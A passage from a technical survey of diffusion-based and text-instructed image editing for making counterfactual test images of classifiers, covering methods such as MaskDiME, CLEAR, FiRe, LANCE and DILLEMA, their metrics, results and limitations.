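Generated seeds are often sharper, but nobody has labelled them. The program has the generator make a teddy bear and accepts that label if the classifier also classifies the result as a teddy bear. If the generator makes something else and the classifier mistakes it for a teddy bear, the seed still passes this check. People in the benchmark judged only the flipped images, so some of the labels that the search seemed to make wrong may have been wrong from the start.

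A generated seed also doesn't show anything real. Even if it resembles a particular photograph, it can't tell a tester why a classifier failed on that photograph or which changes to it would cause a failure. The diffusion models, the strongest generators in these studies, always started from random noise. To edit a given photograph with one, a tester must first invert the photograph, which introduces reconstruction errors, and can then use a classifier's gradients to guide the edit.

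## Editing a photograph with a diffusion model steered by the classifier

A diffusion model can edit a real photograph if it starts from a noisy copy of that photograph instead of pure noise. The noise hides fine detail but leaves the overall layout, so the model can fill in somewhat different detail. Classifier guidance steers this process by making a small change to the image at each denoising step, in the direction that would raise the classifier's score for a chosen target class.

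Most researchers who edit photographs this way want to explain a classifier's predictions rather than find its errors, so testers need to interpret the success figures for these methods carefully.

### The common recipe

To make the noisy copy, the program mixes the photograph x with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. When a_t is 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 times the photograph and 0.6 times the noise. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from step 60 of a 200-step process, and *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) starts from step 100.

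The model then removes the noise. At each step it predicts the average μ and the variance Σ of the slightly cleaner image that should come next. Guidance moves the average before the program draws that image:

guided average = μ − s · Σ · (gradient of L)

Here s is the guidance strength and L is a loss. In the method of Guo and colleagues, one term of L falls as the target class's score rises. Two other terms penalise differences from the original photograph, in pixels and in the features that another neural network extracts.

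By Bayes's rule, the direction that makes an image more probable as a member of class y is the sum of the diffusion model's direction towards realistic images of any kind and the classifier's gradient towards y.

However, the classifier was trained on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image is unreliable. One option is to run the whole denoising process at every step and give the classifier the clean result. This is slow. DiME, an early method that does this, takes around 1,800 steps per image, according to Oueslati and colleagues. A faster option is to use the model's current estimate of the noise to solve the mixing formula for x, which gives a rough clean image in one step.

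Many programs also use a mask, a map of the pixels that may change. Outside the mask, they replace the edited image at each step with an equally noisy copy of the original.

In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) replace random noising with inversion, which converts a photograph into a series of noise maps. They then run the model again with an altered instruction, and the number of early steps they skip controls how closely the result resembles the original. The instruction comes from the difference between the average embeddings of two classes of images, so the method needs no classifier gradient and works with few examples.

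### Noise level and guidance strength

Researchers score the edited images with several automatic measures:

- The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class.
- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the average and spread of neural-network features in two sets of images. A lower value means that the edited images are more like real ones as a group.
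- sFID is the same distance after a random split of the photographs into two halves. The program edits one half and compares it with the untouched other half, and researchers average ten such runs.
- MNAC, the mean number of attributes changed, counts how many facial attributes differ after the edit, according to a separate network.

Most pixels in an edited photograph are unchanged, and they dominate the FID, so an editor that returned every photograph unchanged would have an FID of zero. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced sFID for this reason.

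The methods in *CLEAR* and *FiRe*, both by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), show how the starting noise affects these measures. In both papers, the researchers added or removed smiles in CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of CelebA. The first column gives the weight of the noise in the starting mixture.

| Noise | Method | Flip rate | FID | MNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | CLEAR | 86.4% | 3.40 | 1.42 |
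| 20% | FiRe | 87.3% | 5.37 | 3.16 |
| 40% | CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| 40% | FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| 60% | CLEAR | 99.9% | 5.42 | 3.27 |
| 60% | FiRe | 99.9% | 8.14 | 1.78 |

With 20% noise, the model can't always alter the face enough to change the classifier's prediction. With 60%, almost every attempt succeeds, but the images are less realistic and more attributes change along with the smile. Both methods use 40% by default, although CLEAR adds the noise to a latent code and FiRe adds it to pixels. Too little noise also worsened the FID, perhaps because guidance pushed the image towards a change that the model couldn't make naturally with so little noise.

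Guidance strength involves a similar compromise. With CLEAR's maximum guidance scale at 4, the flip rate was 93.5% and the FID was 2.21. At the default of 8, the flip rate rose to 99.6% with no loss of realism. At 12, the flip rate rose by only 0.1 points, to 99.7%, while the FID rose to 5.82 and the MNAC from 1.30 to 3.40. The best setting also varies between collections. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME's default settings flipped only 41% of CelebA-HQ images, and a larger guidance scale raised this to 97%.

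### From DiME to adaptive masks

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, the first method to use guided diffusion for this kind of explanation. It edited CelebA faces, and its changes could spread over the whole picture. That year, Augustin and colleagues extended guidance to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using a second classifier to make the gradients more meaningful. Jeanneret and colleagues followed DiME with ACE, which runs an adversarial attack on the photograph and uses the diffusion model as a filter. ACE then keeps the changes where the result differs most from the original and restores the rest of the photograph.

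MaskDiME, from February 2026, keeps DiME's loss but replaces the repeated denoising with the one-step estimate. On CelebA smiles, this change alone lowered the flip rate to 55.2% and raised the FID to 95.76. Multiplying the guidance by 8 brought the flip rate to 100%, but the FID was still 15.94. MaskDiME fixes this by limiting where the guidance acts. At each step, only the pixels with the largest classifier gradients (the top 5% for smiles) and their close neighbours can change. A smaller mask within this region controls which changes enter the clean image that the classifier receives.

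With both masks, the FID fell to 0.71 and the flip rate stayed at 100%. A fixed mask gave an FID of 4.21, so following the classifier's changing gradient was useful. MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

### CLEAR, step by step

CLEAR, from October 2026, edits photographs in a latent space and uses flow matching instead of ordinary diffusion. It needs no extra training, but like HyNeA, it requires access to the classifier's gradients.

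1. A VAE encodes the photograph as a latent code. The program mixes 60% of this code with 40% random noise.
2. The flow model predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which the noisy code should move to become a natural image. The program follows v in a straight line to the end and decodes the result, which gives a rough clean picture.
3. Outside the current editable region, the program replaces this picture with the photograph's own pixels. It then gives the combined picture to the classifier.
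4. The program computes how the classifier's loss for the target class depends on the latent code. The guidance u points in the direction that reduces this loss fastest.
5. The program weakens any part of u that points against v, and limits the guidance to at most the length of v.
6. Grad-CAM, a method that scores how much each part of a picture contributes to a class, provides a new editable region. CLEAR takes the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, keeps the largest connected patch and widens it slightly.
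7. The latent code takes a small step. Inside the region it follows v plus the guidance, and elsewhere it follows v alone. The program repeats steps 2 to 7 until it has taken 20 steps.
8. The VAE decodes the final code, and the program pastes back the original pixels outside the final region.

Encoding and decoding alone change a photograph slightly, so pasting is needed to keep the pixels outside the region identical to the originals. But because the region comes from the classifier's scores, it may not contain everything relevant to the edit, and the edge of the pasted area may look unnatural.

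### Splitting the guidance

Step 5 is CLEAR's main new idea. The flow model moves the code towards a natural image, and the classifier's guidance moves it towards the target class. These directions may partly oppose each other. CLEAR checks the dot product u · v. If it is zero or positive, u stays as it is. If it is negative, CLEAR splits u into a part along the line of v and a part at right angles to it:

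u_along = (u · v / |v|²) v

u_across = u − u_along

It then calculates how strongly the directions conflict, and reduces only the opposing part:

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, with a maximum of 1

û = u_across + (1 − β) u_along

As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let v = (2, 0), so that moving right leads to a natural image, and let u = (−0.7, 2.4). Their dot product is −1.4, so they conflict. The part of u that opposes v is (−0.7, 0), and the part at right angles to v is (0, 2.4). The lengths of u and v are 2.5 and 2, so the cosine between them is −1.4 / 5 = −0.28, and β is 0.56. CLEAR therefore keeps 44% of the opposing part, which gives û = (−0.308, 2.4).

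û has a length of about 2.42 and is longer than v, so CLEAR multiplies û by 0.83 before adding it to v. The table compares the result with those of two simpler rules under the same limit on length.

| Rule for the opposing part | Guidance before the limit | Final velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | (−0.7, 2.4) | (1.44, 1.92) |
| CLEAR | (−0.308, 2.4) | (1.75, 1.98) |
| Remove all of it | (0, 2.4) | (2.00, 2.00) |

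All three velocities move the code upwards, towards the target class, by similar amounts. They differ in how much progress to the right they lose.

Real conflicts are usually milder than this one. Zeng and colleagues found that CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part on average, depending on the task. If β was rarely at its maximum, the average cosine was only about −0.06 to −0.08, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The small correction still had a clear effect on CelebA-HQ smiles. Keeping the whole opposing part raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, with a flip rate of 99.7%. Removing it entirely gave an FID of 3.66 and reduced the flip rate to 95.6%.

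### Results on faces and ImageNet

For ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier and three pairs of similar classes, editing images of each class toward the other. A sorrel is a reddish-brown horse. Each cell gives the flip rate, then the FID.

| Task | DiME | MaskDiME | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.0%, 18.1 | 99.4%, 2.51 | 99.6%, 2.18 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 97.0%, 18.7 | 99.6%, 4.43 | 100%, 4.11 |
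| Sorrel and zebra | 0%, 222.9 | 99.7%, 32.5 | 99.9%, 24.3 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 0%, 322.8 | 100%, 36.2 | 100%, 26.7 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 0%, 268.2 | 100%, 37.4 | 100%, 21.6 |

On 1,000 CelebA-HQ images, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME on the same hardware. Speed is its clearest advantage, because its flip rate is practically the same as MaskDiME's and the difference in FID on faces is small. Without the final pasting step, CLEAR's FID on smiles would be 3.52, worse than MaskDiME's, so its lead there depends on unedited pixels. Its sFID on smiles was 17.4, compared with 18.1 for MaskDiME.

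The ImageNet improvement over MaskDiME is larger, but CLEAR does not have the best FID there. RCSB, a slower method from 2025 that edits within a fixed region, scored 8.0, 23.0 and 17.2 on the three pairs. DiME's zeros come from another team's experiments and may partly reflect poor tuning, given how much DiME improved on CelebA-HQ after one change of setting.

### Other ways to reach the target class

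FiRe, from August 2026, keeps the image at 40% noise instead of moving from noisy to clean, and changes it up to 15 times at that level. After each change, a network predicts a clean image in one step, and the program stops once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85. One mask records every region edited so far, so that a half-finished change can continue, and a softer mask controls which changes appear in the picture.

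Zeng and colleagues report that FiRe was about three times as fast as MaskDiME on CelebA smiles, at 6.4 minutes for 1,000 images. On CelebA-HQ, its FID was 1.98 for smiles and 3.02 for age, both slightly better than those of the later CLEAR. However, each new collection of images requires a new clean-image network, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors. Without early stopping, the flip rate was still 99.9%, but the FID on smiles rose from 1.98 to 3.47, because editing after the classifier's output has changed mostly adds unnecessary changes.

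C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, pushes the image towards the target class using a layer inside the diffusion model instead of the external classifier. The layer represents named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", with one number each. To add a smile, the program sets the smile number to 1 and the model redraws the face. The classifier's gradient only helps to choose which regions may change. On CelebA smiles, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9%, compared with 99.8% for a latent-space version of the method by Augustin and colleagues. C-VCE changed the pixels about 31% less on average and avoided the glowing teeth that the other method sometimes produced.

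Images that fail to flip under C-VCE may reveal errors in the classifier. If the diffusion model has added an obvious smile and the classifier still outputs "not smiling", the classifier is wrong. But an image can also fail to flip because the edit failed. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, C-VCE's flip rate was 1.3%, because that combination is rare in CelebA and the model left the faces mostly unchanged. The comparison method added beards and reached 74.8%, often with visible artifacts. A generator that avoids rare combinations makes more natural pictures, but it can't be used to test a classifier on unusual cases.

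CounterFlow removes both the noising and the step-by-step guidance. Sevellec and colleagues train a flow model to turn an image of one class directly into an image of another. For training, they pair each image with a similar one from the target class and add a loss that rewards changing the classifier's prediction. To edit a new image, the program follows the learned path in 40 steps without using the classifier again. The classifier assigned 99.6% of the edited MNIST digits and 100% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the target class. Both datasets contain small images, so the results don't show whether the method would work on full-sized photographs.

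In most of the CounterFlow paths that Sevellec and colleagues plot, the predicted class changes early, and the rest of the path makes the image look convincingly like the new class. An image just after the change could be more useful to a tester than the final one, because people might still assign it to the old class.

### Why a near-perfect flip rate is not a list of errors

CLEAR's flip rate of 99.9% between sorrels and zebras measures how often the classifier's answer changed, not how often it was wrong. If the edit works as intended and gives the horse stripes, the picture now shows a zebra and the new answer is right.

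Some flips may still be classifier errors. An edit can stop too early, so that the classifier labels an animal "zebra" when people would call it a horse. The flip rate counts this image the same as one that shows a perfect zebra. Only human labels could distinguish the two, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual images generally lack ground-truth annotations.

These images can help a tester indirectly by showing which features to test. Augustin and colleagues edited a photograph of a mosque into a stupa, a domed Buddhist monument, and into a church, for three classifiers. The edits mostly altered the roof and towers, which are sensible features for a classifier to rely on. If they had altered the sky instead, a developer would have reason to suspect a shortcut and could test for it by changing the sky and leaving the building alone.

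A test can also use two classifiers. Zeng and colleagues used FiRe, guided by a classifier that detects pacemakers, to remove them from chest X-rays. Removing the pacemaker changes the correct answer for that classifier, but a second classifier that diagnoses a lung disease should give the same diagnosis before and after, provided that the edit has left the lungs unchanged. If the diagnosis changes, the pacemaker was probably influencing it.

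### Hidden adversarial noise

Guidance can also fail in the opposite way, by changing the classifier's prediction while the picture looks almost the same, much like a traditional adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues showed this with a Swin Transformer, a modern ImageNet classifier. When they tried to turn a ladybird into a weevil, the picture hardly changed, but the classifier labelled it "weevil" with 99% confidence.

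Such an image still shows a ladybird, so the classifier has made an error. But the error is only another example of the old finding about pixel noise, and doesn't show which visible features the classifier associates with weevils.

The automatic measures give good scores to edits with this problem. Invisible changes can produce a flip rate of 100%, an FID close to zero and no changed attributes. The methods therefore need built-in protection against such changes, and people need to look at the results.

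Augustin and colleagues add a robust classifier, one trained to resist adversarial noise, because its gradients tend to correspond to visible features. Their program computes both classifiers' gradients and measures the angle between them. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, it uses the robust gradient. Otherwise it turns the robust gradient towards the ordinary one until the angle is exactly 30 degrees. The resulting direction is

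0.87 × (ordinary direction) + 0.5 × (part of the robust direction at right angles to it)

where each direction has length 1. A small step this way still raises the target score of the classifier under study, and the robust part adds visible features.

This makes it harder to say which classifier the image explains. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) argues that when the two gradients differ greatly, the explanation comes mainly from the robust model. The formula gives the ordinary classifier more weight, but that classifier's contribution may be invisible. The paper's method restricts the edit to small regions chosen in advance, which removes adversarial patterns from the background. MaskDiME and CLEAR also restrict the region. A mask can't prevent adversarial patterns inside the region, where these methods depend on the generator to keep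 the image natural.

ACE uses the diffusion model as protection. The attack changes the pixels of an image x′, but before the classifier receives x′, the program adds a little noise and removes it with the diffusion model. This also removes most faint, fine-grained patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive. On CelebA, Jeanneret and colleagues used only 5 of the model's 50 noise steps, partly because the program must carry gradients back through every step it uses. The filter makes hidden noise less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists attacks that work backwards through this kind of filter among the established techniques.

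Even visible changes may not look realistic to people. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge images from three methods, all made for a robust classifier. They found meaningful changes in 62% of the images from Augustin and colleagues' own method, but rated only 35% of them realistic. A method called Blended Diffusion had the highest realism rating, 52%, despite having the worst FID of the three, so FID is evidently a poor substitute for asking people whether images look realistic. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call an image realistic even if it did not show the target class.

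### Attacks that keep the label

Some researchers use diffusion models to deliberately cause errors while keeping the image's true label, which is much closer to a tester's aim. Alotaibi and Ahmed list 18 papers on such attacks against image classifiers and describe two main methods.

One recipe, used by the method DiffAttack, starts by inverting the photograph into a latent code. The program changes the code slightly, denoises it and measures the classifier's score for the correct class. It then adjusts the code to lower that score, with limits that keep the picture's structure close to the original. Because the change passes through the diffusion model, it tends to appear as altered texture or shading instead of random-looking noise.

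The other method uses classifier guidance, as DiME and CLEAR do, but with a different goal. The program steers each denoising step away from the correct class, or towards a wrong one, while a text description, a class label or a mask keeps the object recognisable. A mask like CLEAR's could also be reversed to protect the object and let only the surroundings change.

Both recipes assume that a small latent change, or a protected object, preserves the true label. In the first, the inversion may already be slightly wrong. Chiquier and colleagues note that the usual deterministic inversion makes a small error at every step, and these errors can add up to a large deviation. In the second, strong guidance may change the object despite the protection.

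Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks by success rate, transfer to other classifiers, number of queries, fluency of any text and ability to evade defences. None of these measures whether people would still give the image its original label. The attacks also don't produce a description of the edit. An attack may have changed the texture of the fur, the light and the background at once, so a tester who finds an error still has to work out which change caused it.

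## Edits written in words

Describing an edit in words before making it makes the intended change clear. A captioning model first describes the photograph. A language model then alters one part of the description, and an image editor redraws the photograph to match. The tester compares the classifier's answers for the two images. The classifier doesn't influence the choice of edit, whereas latent searches and classifier guidance depend on its scores throughout.

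### From caption to altered caption

LANCE, the 2023 system by Prabhu and colleagues, is an early complete version of this pipeline. It uses a model called BLIP-2 to write captions of at least 20 words, so that each has enough detail to edit. Its caption editor makes one of five kinds of change. The table applies each kind to the caption "a bicycle replica with a clock as the front wheel". The last column gives the share of edits that were of the right kind in a hand check of 500 captions.

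| Kind of edit | Example | Correct edits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | bicycle → unicycle | 92% |
| Object | clock → pizza | 84% |
| Adjective | bicycle → rusty bicycle | 82% |
| Background | adds "on a stormy day" | 92% |
| Domain | becomes a painting of the bicycle | 98% |

To train the caption editor, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 600 example edits for captions of everyday photographs. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a smaller language model, on these examples. They used LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them.

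Two filters check the altered caption. One removes edits to words that are close in meaning to the photograph's label, such as changing "dog" to "cat" in a photograph labelled "dog". The other removes edits that barely change the caption's meaning. In the hand check, the filters caught 98.4% of the edits they should have removed. But the label filter does not check whether an edit brings in a different class, so it let through the schnauzers pulling the dogsled.

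### Redrawing only what the words changed

LANCE edits the photograph with Stable Diffusion. Changing one word of a description and generating again may change the whole picture. Prompt-to-prompt editing reduces this problem by reusing attention maps. In the diffusion model, each word has a cross-attention map, which records how strongly the word affects each part of the picture. The program saves the maps for the original caption and inserts them while it generates from the altered one, so if "yellow" replaces "silver", "yellow" acts on the part of the picture that "silver" did. The program also reuses self-attention maps, which relate parts of the picture to one another and so help preserve the layout.

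This works directly on pictures that the model has generated itself. A real photograph first needs inversion, and the usual method fails because of a technique called classifier-free guidance. Despite its name, this technique is unrelated to the classifier under test. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference:

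prediction = empty + w × (caption − empty)

A large guidance scale w makes the picture match the caption closely, but it also magnifies small inversion errors, so denoising no longer reproduces the original photograph.

Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the empty caption. The program first inverts the photograph with a small w and saves the latent code z_k at every step k. It then denoises with the usual large w. At each step, it adjusts the numerical representation of the empty caption, ∅_k, to minimise

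‖z_(k−1) − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²

Here c is the caption, ẑ_k is the current latent code, and S is one denoising step. The adjustment keeps the new path close to the saved one without changing the caption or the model's weights.

In an example with invented numbers, a prediction of 1.00 would keep the path on course. The caption gives 1.10, the empty caption gives 0.90, and w is 7.5, so the combined prediction is 0.90 + 7.5 × (1.10 − 0.90) = 2.40, which is far too high. If the program adjusts the empty caption until it gives about 1.115, the combined prediction becomes 1.115 + 7.5 × (1.10 − 1.115), or about 1.00. The program saves the adjusted empty caption for each step and reuses it with the altered caption.

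The fraction of denoising steps that reuse the original self-attention maps must be tuned for every edit. Changing a colour can keep the original layout for most of the process, but changing the background requires reusing the maps for fewer steps so that the layout can change too. LANCE tries several values and scores the results with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same numerical space. It subtracts the original image's representation from the edited image's, does the same for the captions, and compares the directions of the two differences. If they are similar, the picture has changed as the captions describe. LANCE discards images that score too low and images that match the original caption better than the altered one.

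### One photograph through the pipeline

One ImageNet photograph with the label "bathing cap" shows a child leaning over the edge of a swimming pool.

1. BLIP-2 writes a caption that mentions the child's swimming suit and "a silver swimming cap".
2. The caption editor makes an adjective edit and changes "silver" to "yellow".
3. The edit leaves the words "swimming cap" in place and changes the meaning enough, so it passes both text filters.
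4. Null-text inversion finds the noise and the adjusted empty captions from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce the photograph.
5. Stable Diffusion generates the picture again from the altered caption, reusing the saved attention maps.
6. The result passes the image checks, and ResNet-50 classifies both versions.

On the original, ResNet-50 assigns 94.7% to "bathing cap" and 2.0% to the next class, "swimming trunks". On the edited picture, "bathing cap" falls to 36.0%, and "tub" is second with 18.8%. The margin between the top two classes drops from 0.927 to 0.172, but the top prediction stays the same, as with the seat belt in the bus.

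Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes within a class and averaged the change in confidence for each group, because a single photograph can't show that ResNet-50 has trouble with yellow caps in general.

### What LANCE found

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context, and it produced 781 edited images. They compared four classifiers on the edited images, on the originals, on photographs that LANCE had inverted and rebuilt without an edit, and on images made by replacing a random word in the caption.

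| Classifier | Original | Rebuilt | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Rebuilding the photographs with null-text inversion hardly affected accuracy, so the method avoids the severe damage that VAEs did to ImageNet photographs. Random word changes made the images almost as different from the originals as LANCE's edits did (FID of 51.6 and 55.4, respectively) but lowered accuracy less. This suggests that LANCE's drop in accuracy is due partly to the content of its edits and not only to poorer image quality.

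The drops of 4 to 8 points are still hard to interpret. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If 5% of the images no longer show the labelled object, even a perfect classifier would lose about 5 points. The mix of classes also changed, and the edited set has 125 swimming caps but only 14 space bars. Swimming caps were among the hardest classes, so part of the drop may come from having more of them.

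The same people rated the images 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to the edit, and 3.7 for the success of the edit itself. Background edits scored lowest for success, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Background edits also changed the classifiers' confidence the most, so some of that effect may come from misplaced changes.

The class-level results are more useful than the overall drops because they give a developer something specific to check. ResNet-50's confidence in "seat belt" changed by 31 percentage points on average when a car became a bus, and its confidence in "sunglasses" changed by 18 points when a photograph became a painting. Prabhu and colleagues then applied the painting edit to all 15 classes, and accuracy fell in 14 of them, by up to 22 points.

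Changing even one word can have side effects, because the image generator has its own associations. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" also changed her clothes. If the classifier then fails, the tester can't tell whether her age or her clothes caused the failure.

### Keeping the outlines with DILLEMA

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces LANCE's specially trained caption editor with prompts to LLaMA-2, a general language model. The first prompt contains the caption and the classifier's task, and LLaMA-2 lists the parts of the caption that can change without changing the right answer. For a street scene, these might be "grey car" and "foggy". With the second prompt it lists alternatives, and with the third it writes a complete new caption. Rewriting the whole caption helps to avoid contradictions, such as the snow-covered desert that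 would result from only replacing "tundra" with "desert" in a caption that also mentions snow. DILLEMA can make several changes at once, which adds variety but makes it harder to find the cause of a failure.

To keep the spatial structure, DILLEMA extracts the edges from the original photograph and passes them to ControlNet, an addition to a diffusion model that makes the new picture follow given outlines. A yellow bird on a twig can become a blue or red bird in the same pose. The edges record shapes and positions but not colour or texture, which DILLEMA generates again from the caption, so details that the caption doesn't mention may change too.

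Baresi and colleagues edited 25 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes five times, which gave 125,000 test images.

| Classifier | Error rate on originals | Error rate on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.5% | 42.3% |

DILLEMA's error rates on the original photographs are surprisingly low. In the LANCE test, ResNet-50 got about 20% of the originals wrong, though those classes were chosen to be hard. Rates as low as DILLEMA's would be normal for photographs that the classifier had seen in training, but Baresi and colleagues don't explain them. If the originals were unusually easy for these classifiers, the contrast with the edited images is exaggerated.

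Baresi and colleagues also paid people online to check whether the edited images kept their labels. In a random sample of 300, all but one did (99.7%). Among images that ResNet-18 had misclassified, 82.7% did. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 53% of all edited images were misclassified and 17% of those had lost their label, at least 9% of the whole set had lost its label, and a random sample of 300 should contain about 28 such images instead of one. The 82.7% is more relevant for estimating genuine errors because it covers the images that count as failures. Baresi and colleagues use it to lower their estimate of the average error rate from 47.0% to 38.9%.

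For 33% of the original images, all five edited versions were misclassified. The redrawing, rather than the changes to the captions, may have caused these failures. DILLEMA's evaluation did not include images redrawn from unaltered captions, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The second test used SHIFT, a set of simulated driving scenes, and a model that assigns a class to every pixel. The share of pixels that the model labelled correctly fell from 97% to 38% for pavements and from 72% to 38% for pedestrians, but only from 99% to 90% for roads. The pedestrian result is less reliable, because people agreed that the edit had preserved the pedestrians in only 11 of 13 images. If an edit erases a pedestrian, the test still counts the model as wrong for not finding one there.

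Baresi and colleagues then retrained the models with edited images included. On SHIFT, they measured the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. This rose from 72.5% to 80.3% on edited scenes and from 85.3% to 88.8% on the original ones. Correct labelling of pedestrians in edited scenes rose from 38% to 62%. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they report accuracy improvements of 52% on edited images and 20% on originals. The 20% can't mean percentage points, because ResNet-18 was already right on almost 95% of the originals. They also say the ImageNet training set included the edited test cases, so some of the gain on edited images may come from training on them.

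### Editors that take instructions

By 2026, testers could give a photograph and a written instruction to a single editor such as FLUX.2, Gemini Image or Qwen-Image-Edit. These editors don't require the tester to write a full caption, invert the photograph or tune attention maps.

Much of the recent evidence about edits written in words comes from tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in free text instead of choosing from fixed classes. These models' error rates don't apply to classifiers, but the editing methods and their failures are relevant to both.

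One such method takes the edit from the model's own explanation. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) first asked a model a question and had it explain its answer. A language model then picked a visual feature from the explanation and wrote an instruction to change it. If the explanation was true, the model's response to the edited picture should reflect the change.

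*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) expanded the method from 120 to 300 image-question pairs and added an automatic check of each edit. In one example, a model identified a sport as rugby because of the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. But an unchanged answer can be correct. If a model recognises a car from its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights should leave the answer the same, but the new explanation shouldn't mention them.

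Both studies also compared editors. In the 2025 study, switching between FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image changed the consistency score by 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching the language model that wrote the instructions and judged the answers changed it by 0.07 to 0.12. With the newer FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, the choice of editor changed the score by only about 0.01. Ding and colleagues concluded that the choice of editor matters little once editors are good enough. Good instructions may matter more, but the same language model wrote the instructions and judged the answers, so the study can't separate the two effects.

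### Instructions for a single local change

An instruction such as "make the cap yellow" leaves the editor free to alter the child or the pool as well. Ding and colleagues therefore give every instruction four parts:

- **Keep** lists what must stay the same, such as a doctor's white coat, his posture and the hospital background.
- **Change** describes the edit, such as replacing the stethoscope with large red headphones.
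- **How** describes the fit, including shadows and perspective.
- **Constraints** lists what must not appear, such as medical tubing.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets similar rules for choosing the edit. The edit must affect only one object or attribute, make a chosen new answer clearly true and the old answer clearly false, and not depend on tiny details or a new camera angle. The instruction must also identify the existing object and its location, describe the replacement, and list what to leave alone. Sun and colleagues wanted the right answer to change, so someone testing a classifier would replace the second rule with a requirement that the original label stay clearly true.

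The editor may still ignore part of the instruction. Ding and colleagues check the result in five steps:

1. A detector finds the target object, and a segmentation model marks its pixels. If the edit adds an object, they use the edited picture for this step, and otherwise the original.
2. The program widens the marked region slightly.
3. It aligns the two pictures, because an editor may shift the whole scene by a few pixels.
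4. It counts a pixel as changed if its colour and local contrast, or the structure around it, differ by more than a set amount.
5. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the region have changed and fewer than 30% outside it.

These limits are generous. If the target covers 40,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel picture, an edit can pass with 5,000 changed pixels inside the region and 280,000 outside it. A tester would want a much stricter limit outside the region for a classifier that may rely on the background. But a strict limit could reject more edits, because editing models can alter a picture even when told to preserve its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports this for no-op edits by Qwen-Image-Edit.

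Ding and colleagues compared the check with two people's judgements of 128 edits. It matched one person's judgement on 115 and the other's on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. A check that accepted every edit would also have scored fairly well, because the first person accepted at least 100 of them and the second at least 112.

Pixel counts also can't show whether the right change happened inside the region. *SafetyPairs* (2025) checks this with yes/no questions. A language model writes roughly five questions for each edit, some about what should have changed and some about what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and the program rejects the edit if any answer is wrong.

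### How often the edits fail

Sun and colleagues started with 5,079 questions about images. Qwen-Image-3.0 produced an edited image for 4,396 of them, or 86.6%. A vision-language model then rejected about a third of these, which left 2,959 pairs, or 58.3% of the original number.

An automatic verifier may also reject the more difficult tests. All four unmodified models that Sun and colleagues tested did better on the edited images than on the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1, for example, answered 80% of questions correctly on the edited images and 54% on the originals. One likely reason is that the rules exclude small details and the verifier accepts only changes it can detect. In classifier testing, the same kind of filter might discard some of the images most likely to expose an error.

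Success also depends on the kind of edit. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports how many images made with Gemini passed its checks.

| What the edit changed | Images made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 133 | 90% |
| Colour | 135 | 89% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 51% |
| Position relative to another object | 208 | 38% |
| Number of objects | 302 | 36% |

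A tester who keeps only successful edits therefore tends to end up with many changes of colour and shape but few of position or number, unless they attempt these harder edits more often.

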